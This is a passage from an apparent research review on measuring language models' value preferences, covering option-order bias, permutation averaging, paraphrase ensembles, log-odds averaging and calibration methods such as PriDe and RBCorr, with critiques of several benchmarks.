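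For some small models, the first interpretation is hard to rule out. After small changes to the prompt, Mistral-7B's ratings of the portraits matched its original ratings little more often than random ratings would have. The results for larger models fit context-dependent values better. When Llama-3.3-70B compared countries, changing the writing task affected its ranking more than changing the wording did, and writing a video script weakened its preference for richer countries under both wordings. Context-dependent values would produce this kind of repeatable change, but the evidence comes from one model's ranking of countries.

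If a model holds several rankings, a new context might change only how often the model uses each one. Researchers could test this by estimating the rankings separately in two contexts and checking whether the same ones appear in both, but in different proportions.

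## Averaging over option orders and paraphrases

A researcher who suspects that a model favours the first option can use *permutation averaging*, which means showing the options in several orders and averaging the answers. A *paraphrase ensemble* combines the answers to several rewordings of one question. Both methods work with any model that returns text. How much they reduce bias depends on how the researcher averages the answers and on whether all the versions share a bias.

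### Building the set of prompts

A full procedure has six steps:

1. Write several rewordings of the question and keep the original among them.
2. Have at least two people confirm, before any data collection, that each version keeps the meaning.
3. Combine every wording with every chosen option order, and assign labels independently of the order.
4. Ask each of the resulting prompts at least twice, to measure the sampling noise.
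5. Average within each wording first and then across wordings, so that a wording with more readable replies doesn't count for more.
6. Report the spread across wordings and orders next to the average.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses both option orders, random labels and four wordings of each question, and samples each prompt repeatedly. With two orders and four wordings, ten samples of each combination would give 80 answers per pair.

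Two options can be ordered in only two ways, but four can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list, by moving the first option to the end each time, leaves fewer orders to test. With four options, four rotations put each option in each position once. The table shows these rotations for a question about what matters most, next to another set of four orders with the same property.

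| Prompt | Rotations | Alternative set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Family, work, leisure, religion | Family, work, religion, leisure |
| 2 | Work, leisure, religion, family | Work, leisure, family, religion |
| 3 | Leisure, religion, family, work | Leisure, religion, work, family |
| 4 | Religion, family, work, leisure | Religion, family, leisure, work |

In the rotations, "work" comes directly after "family" three times and never directly before it. If a particular neighbour changes the model's response to an option, averaging over the rotations keeps that effect. In the alternative set, each option directly follows each of the others exactly once. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) sorts the options alphabetically before rotating them, so two researchers who list the same options in different orders get the same prompts, but the neighbours remain unbalanced.

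The exact set of orders may matter little in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets gave similar results to rotations, provided each option appeared under each letter once. According to the review in *GYROval*, four rotations raised the accuracy of that study's models on MMLU by 4.9 percentage points and reduced the unevenness between letters by 8.7.

Rating scales can be reordered in fewer ways than unordered lists of options. A scale that runs "Rather important, Not at all important, Very important, Not very important" would confuse people too, so the only natural alternative is to reverse the scale. On a four-point scale, reversal keeps the outer options at the ends and the inner options in the middle. Averaging over the two orders therefore cancels a preference for the first option over the last, but not a preference for the ends of the list over the middle. A model that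 favors the ends will still seem to hold stronger opinions than its response to the content justifies.

### Probabilities or log-odds

In the simple choice model, averaging probabilities over both option orders makes a preference look weaker. Suppose the content favours option $x$ over option $y$ by $d = 0.5$ in log-odds, and coming first adds $b = 1.5$ while coming second subtracts it. The log-odds of $x$ are then $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$ when it comes first and $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$ when it comes second, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. Their average is about 0.57, whereas the probability without the order effect would be 0.62.

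Averaging the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{0.88 + 0.27}{2} \approx 0.57,$$

which is too close to one half. Averaging the log-odds gives $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$, which converts back to 0.62. The table repeats the calculation for a model without an order effect and for one with an effect twice as large. The last column assumes that the model always outputs its likelier answer, as it does at temperature zero.

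| $b$ | $x$ first | $x$ second | Average probability | From average log-odds | Share choosing $x$ at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

All three models have the same preference, but averaged probabilities make the third look almost indifferent. At temperature zero, the second and third both pick whichever option comes first, so they look completely indifferent.

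*OSCAR* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. Near a tie, averaging probabilities over both orders multiplies the log-odds by

$$1 - \tanh^2(b/2).$$

For $b = 1.5$ the factor is 0.60, and for $b = 3$ it is 0.18. The average still falls on the correct side of one half, so averaged probabilities are good enough to tell which of two options a model prefers. They are a poor basis for judging how strong that preference is or comparing its strength between models.

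Averaging log-odds is exact only if the separate effects of content and position add up. The *AnyJev Technical Report* proves this for any number of options under rotation. Averaging can also be difficult in practice, because researchers using hosted models often have only sampled answers, and if all ten replies choose $x$, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, avoid that problem by estimating $b$ from many comparisons at once. They fit a score for each item and one order effect for each model to the counts of choices, so they need no token probabilities. They developed the method for models that judge other models' replies, but the equations are the same as for values. It doesn't even require showing each pair in both orders. Suppose a model sees $x$ before $y$, $y$ before $z$, and $z$ before $x$. Adding up the three log-odds in favour of the first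 item cancels all the scores:

$$(s_x - s_y + b) + (s_y - s_z + b) + (s_z - s_x + b) = 3b.$$

With enough samples of these three prompts, the researcher can work out the order effect and subtract it. This assumes that $b$ is the same for every pair.

### When a model always answers A

Mazeika and colleagues pool a model's answers over both option orders. If the model picks the same letter in both orders, they treat it as indifferent between the options. This in effect averages the probabilities across the two orders. They illustrate this interpretation with GPT-4o's choice between a sum of money and a car.

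| Sum offered | Money listed first | Money listed second |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

GPT-4o answered A in both orders only at $3,000, which shows that its preferences respond to the amount. But a model with a constant lean towards A could give the same answers without being indifferent at $3,000. Answering A in both orders shows only that the lean is stronger than the preference, whichever option the model prefers.

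Testing more closely spaced amounts would locate the tie. Suppose GPT-4o switched from the car to the money at $2,000 when the money came first, and at $8,000 when it came second. If its utility rises with the logarithm of the sum, the tie is at $4,000, halfway between the two on a log scale. Pooling the two orders would instead score every amount between $2,000 and $8,000 as a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, which helps when the order effect is moderate but less when it is large. With $d = 1$, the model would choose $x$ 73% of the time if order had no effect. If $b = 4$, however, there is a 58% chance that it picks the first option in all twenty replies, ten in each order.

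Utilities fit better when they are based on both option orders, which is a good reason to pool the orders. But the better fit can't show that a model is indifferent when it picks the same letter in both orders, because pooling would also improve the fit if picking that letter were a habit unrelated to the outcomes. Order mainly decides close choices, as in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, so pooling harms close comparisons most and does little harm to comparisons between very different outcomes.

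Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found a case where averaging over the two option orders hid a large bias. They gave nine models 18 workplace and value dilemmas, mostly in Korean, and required a one-letter answer. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for each side in half of those runs, the averaged score was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model that picks each side half the time in either order.

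They summarised each model with an index that is 1 if the model always takes the same side of a dilemma and 0 if every average is 50–50. They also counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both option orders. The table gives the results for two models under different forms of access.

| Model and access | Locked dilemmas | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, command-line client | 61% | 0.34 |
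| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, client with a small token budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 22% | 0.63 |

An indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance, so only the 61% and 100% rates clearly show a habit of choosing a particular letter. Reasoning might have created new preferences in the models, but it can't explain the first change in Opus, because reasoning was off in both of those conditions. The low index came from how the researchers accessed the model, and reporting only the average would have made Opus look neutral.

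Won and colleagues recommend publishing the share of locked questions with every averaged score. Chetvergov and colleagues give a choice that changes with the option order a weight of zero but keep it in the total. This counts a habit of picking the same letter as a tie, a weakness shared by plain averaging at temperature zero. Offering indifference as an answer is a more direct way to check for it. *Mind the Gap* offers "Equal" and "Depends" options, leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports how often each model gave them.

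### Estimating the bias and removing it

Asking every question in four orders quadruples the cost. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe, which rotates the options on a small share of the questions, estimates the bias from those, and corrects the rest. For each question in the small set, it averages the log-probability of each letter over the rotations:

$$\text{prior}(A) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4}\log P_r(A)\right).$$

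Because every option has appeared under each letter once, the effect of the content is the same for all four letters and cancels out. This leaves an estimate of the model's combined bias towards each letter and its position. PriDe averages these estimates over the small set, then divides the letter probabilities on every other question by the averages and rescales the results to total 1.

Suppose the estimated leans toward A, B, C and D are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and on a new question the model gives those letters probabilities of 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. The correction lowers A from 45% to 30% and raises C from 25% to 34%, so the model's answer changes from A to C. If the small set is 5% of the questions, the procedure takes an average of 1.15 prompts per question instead of four.

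The division needs token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled replies to each prompt. This is expensive and gives poor estimates for letters the model rarely chooses.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) also requires token probabilities. It averages each option's log-probability over about 100 questions on which each option is correct equally often, then subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on all other questions. On a reading-comprehension test, this raised the accuracy of the text-completion version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to about 88%.

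Questions about values have no correct answers that could be used to balance the set. If a model agrees with 80 of 100 statements because of their content, subtracting its average would remove most of that agreement as if it were bias. Including the negation of every statement would balance the set, since a consistent respondent should agree with about half of the statements. But careful negations are hard to write, and a person can reasonably reject both a statement and its opposite.

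*Batch calibration* has the same difficulty because it subtracts the average over whatever questions it is given. *Contextual calibration* instead measures the model's lean when filler such as "N/A" replaces the question. This assumes nothing about the real questions, but in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests it lowered the text-completion Llama's accuracy on four-option questions by 9.5 to 14 points. A model's lean on filler can evidently differ from its lean on a real question.

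Estimates of bias also transfer poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both evenness and accuracy. By this standard, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats. Zheng and colleagues had reported reasonable transfer between subject areas, but they used a looser standard and more similar questions. Because estimates rarely transfer between prompt formats, a researcher using a paraphrase ensemble should estimate the bias again for each template.

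| Method | Needs token probabilities? | Main difficulty with values |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation averaging | No | Average probabilities understate preferences |
| Fitted order effect | No | Assumes one effect for all pairs |
| PriDe | Yes, or many samples | Assumes one bias for all questions |
| RBCorr | Yes | Needs a balanced set of answers |
| Batch calibration | Yes | Can remove real agreement |
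| Contextual calibration | Yes | Filler may not reveal the relevant bias |

*GYROval* concludes that permutation is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. This is slightly too strong, because fitting the order effect also requires only the model's choices. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) proposes another method that needs only choices, which sends a model many prompts without content and counts the positions it picks. It then uses the counts to decide where to put the correct answer. Questions about values have no correct answer, so only the counting step is useful for them.

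In a preliminary test with Claude 3 Haiku, Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the options. The model then chose each position almost equally often, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about the level of guessing. Even choices across positions are therefore a bad target on their own, because random guessing also produces them.

### How much signal is left

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the strongest warning of this kind in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. All of them favoured the option labelled A, the smallest most strongly.

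Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged the probabilities over every order of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many. The text-completion models' answers were then split almost evenly among the options on every question. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 was closest to the American population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

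A model with nearly uniform answers will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in opinion surveys, including World Values Survey questions. Earlier work had reported that text-completion models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups gave the most evenly spread answers in the surveys concerned.

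Two things limit how far the result extends to values. First, a language model has no sex or health insurance, so there was little for the questions to measure. Second, the averaging may have hidden some preferences. A model with $d = 1$ and $b = 3$ prefers one option by 73% to 27% on content, but its averaged probability for that option is 55%. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that averaging over rotations flattened the distributions. Small models that lean strongly towards A would be expected to have a nearly uniform average whether or not they also have a modest preference on content.

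Averages over many questions can look stable while individual answers change. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested this in September 2026 on a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B. The test asks about members of social groups without giving enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Han asked each of 1,402 questions in all three rotations of the answer options, at temperature zero. Using a single rotation changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points compared with the average of all three. But on 7.8% of the questions (about 109), the model switched between "unknown" and naming someone.

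The overall rate moved so little because the position of "unknown" already varied from question to question. The model chose it 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% when it came second or third. If it had always come first, the rate would have been 1.8 points too low. Shuffling the options across questions therefore keeps position from skewing an average without extra queries, but it doesn't remove the effect of position on the answer to a particular question.

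Small changes in a score can matter if a study has a pass mark. Han decided in advance that the model had to answer "unknown" at least 93% of the time to pass. Across ten random orderings of the options on 8,139 questions, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the model failed eight times and passed twice. The test measures caution about stereotypes, not a ranking of values, but option order can also change the result of a study that ranks one value above another by a narrow margin.

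### Combining paraphrases

An early study that averaged over paraphrases shows how the choice of average can go wrong. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) put 249 World Values Survey questions to six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, to find out which age groups the models resembled. It used eight prompts for each question, which differed in how they numbered the question, wrote out the options and asked for the answer.

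The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of questions. On 68.1% of questions, at least six of the eight prompts produced the most common answer. Liu and colleagues judged averaging acceptable because, on 95.5% of questions, more than half of the prompts produced the most common answer or one next to it. That test is lenient, because three of the four options on a four-point question pass when the most common answer is one of the middle two, and both answers to a yes-or-no question always pass.

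Averaging also makes sense only when the option numbers represent amounts. One question asks which national goal matters most, where 1 is keeping order, 2 is giving people more say, 3 is fighting rising prices and 4 is protecting free speech. If the model answers 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, the average is 2, a goal it never chose. For such questions it is better to report the share of prompts on which the model chose each option. The options also kept the same numbers and order in the published prompt variants, so a bias towards answering "1" would have affected all of them alike.

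More recent studies acknowledge these problems but don't always address them. *GYROval*, from September 2026, reviews the case for reordering options in detail, but its main run used a fixed order and no paraphrases because a pilot had found no substantial order effect. The pilot's records don't include its sample size, the models tested or the effect sizes.

The fixed order matters because the options that raise the score are not evenly split between first and second position. *GYROval* scores a model by how often it chooses the secular or emancipative action over the traditional or obedient one. In the 141 scenarios whose wording reveals which option raises the score, that option comes second 129 times. The second option is also slightly longer and more cautiously phrased on average. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more secular and more emancipative than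 it is.

The benchmark's main result, that models keep their rank order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, can't rule this out, because a lean towards the second option would raise a model's score under all of those conditions and so make its rank more stable. *GYROval* asked most models each question 30 times at temperature zero, and in the typical model about 99.5% of the repeats agreed. Asking each question 15 times in each option order would have required no extra runs. Its review cites an experiment with models as judges in which GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 60.9% to 62.5% when a fixed number of runs was spread over different orders instead of repeating one. A counterbalanced rerun on some of the models is planned.

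Using paraphrases need not multiply the number of queries either. Ten wordings asked once each give a more precise average than one wording asked ten times, according to the variance formula for repeated prompts. The same review describes PromptEval, a method that gives different questions to different templates and uses a statistical model to estimate results for the combinations it skips. On MMLU, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with as many queries as running two in full. But a study of values would have to check that the statistical model suits its questions.

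### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging over versions of a question removes a bias only if the bias shifts the answers in different directions across versions. A model that tends to agree with statements will agree with "Leisure is important in life" and with any faithful paraphrase of it, so the average will be precise but inflated. To expose this tendency, the questionnaire has to include statements for which agreement means the opposite.

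*GYROval* describes evidence from Meyer and colleagues that the problem is large. They gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires containing statements worded in opposite directions. In people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement correlates negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, as it should if they respond to the content. In the models, the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. General response habits explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Rewording the statements without reversing their direction would not reveal these habits.

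Averaging over orders can also pick the wrong option when the position bias depends on the content. Suppose coming first adds 2 to the log-odds of $x$ but only 1 to those of $y$, perhaps because $x$ is longer. If the content slightly favours $y$, so that $d = -0.3$, the log-odds of $x$ are 1.7 when $x$ comes first and −1.3 when $y$ does. Their average is 0.2, which favours $x$ even though the content favours $y$. Using options of similar length and tone makes this error less likely, as does repeating the comparison with each option reworded.

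The average also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Suppose a model chooses leisure over work 80% of the time when the question asks what is "important" and 40% of the time when it asks what "matters". Eight wordings of the first kind and two of the second give an average of 72%. The opposite mix gives 48%, so the model appears to slightly prefer work. Neither mix is more correct, because nobody has a list of all acceptable wordings from which to draw a fair sample. Researchers can avoid choosing a mix of gain and loss wordings by stating both probabilities in one prompt, but most paraphrases have no such neutral version.

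Adding wordings can also add noise. *GYROval* reports that Nguyen and Ahmad reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of their most unstable question from 1.45 to 0.95 by returning to the original survey wording. Researchers comparing a model with human respondents have good reason to give the original wording extra weight, because those people answered it. For other purposes, how to weight the wordings is a matter of judgement. Fixing the list of wordings before collecting answers prevents researchers from choosing the mix that gives the more striking result, and publishing the result for each wording lets readers leave out any they object to.
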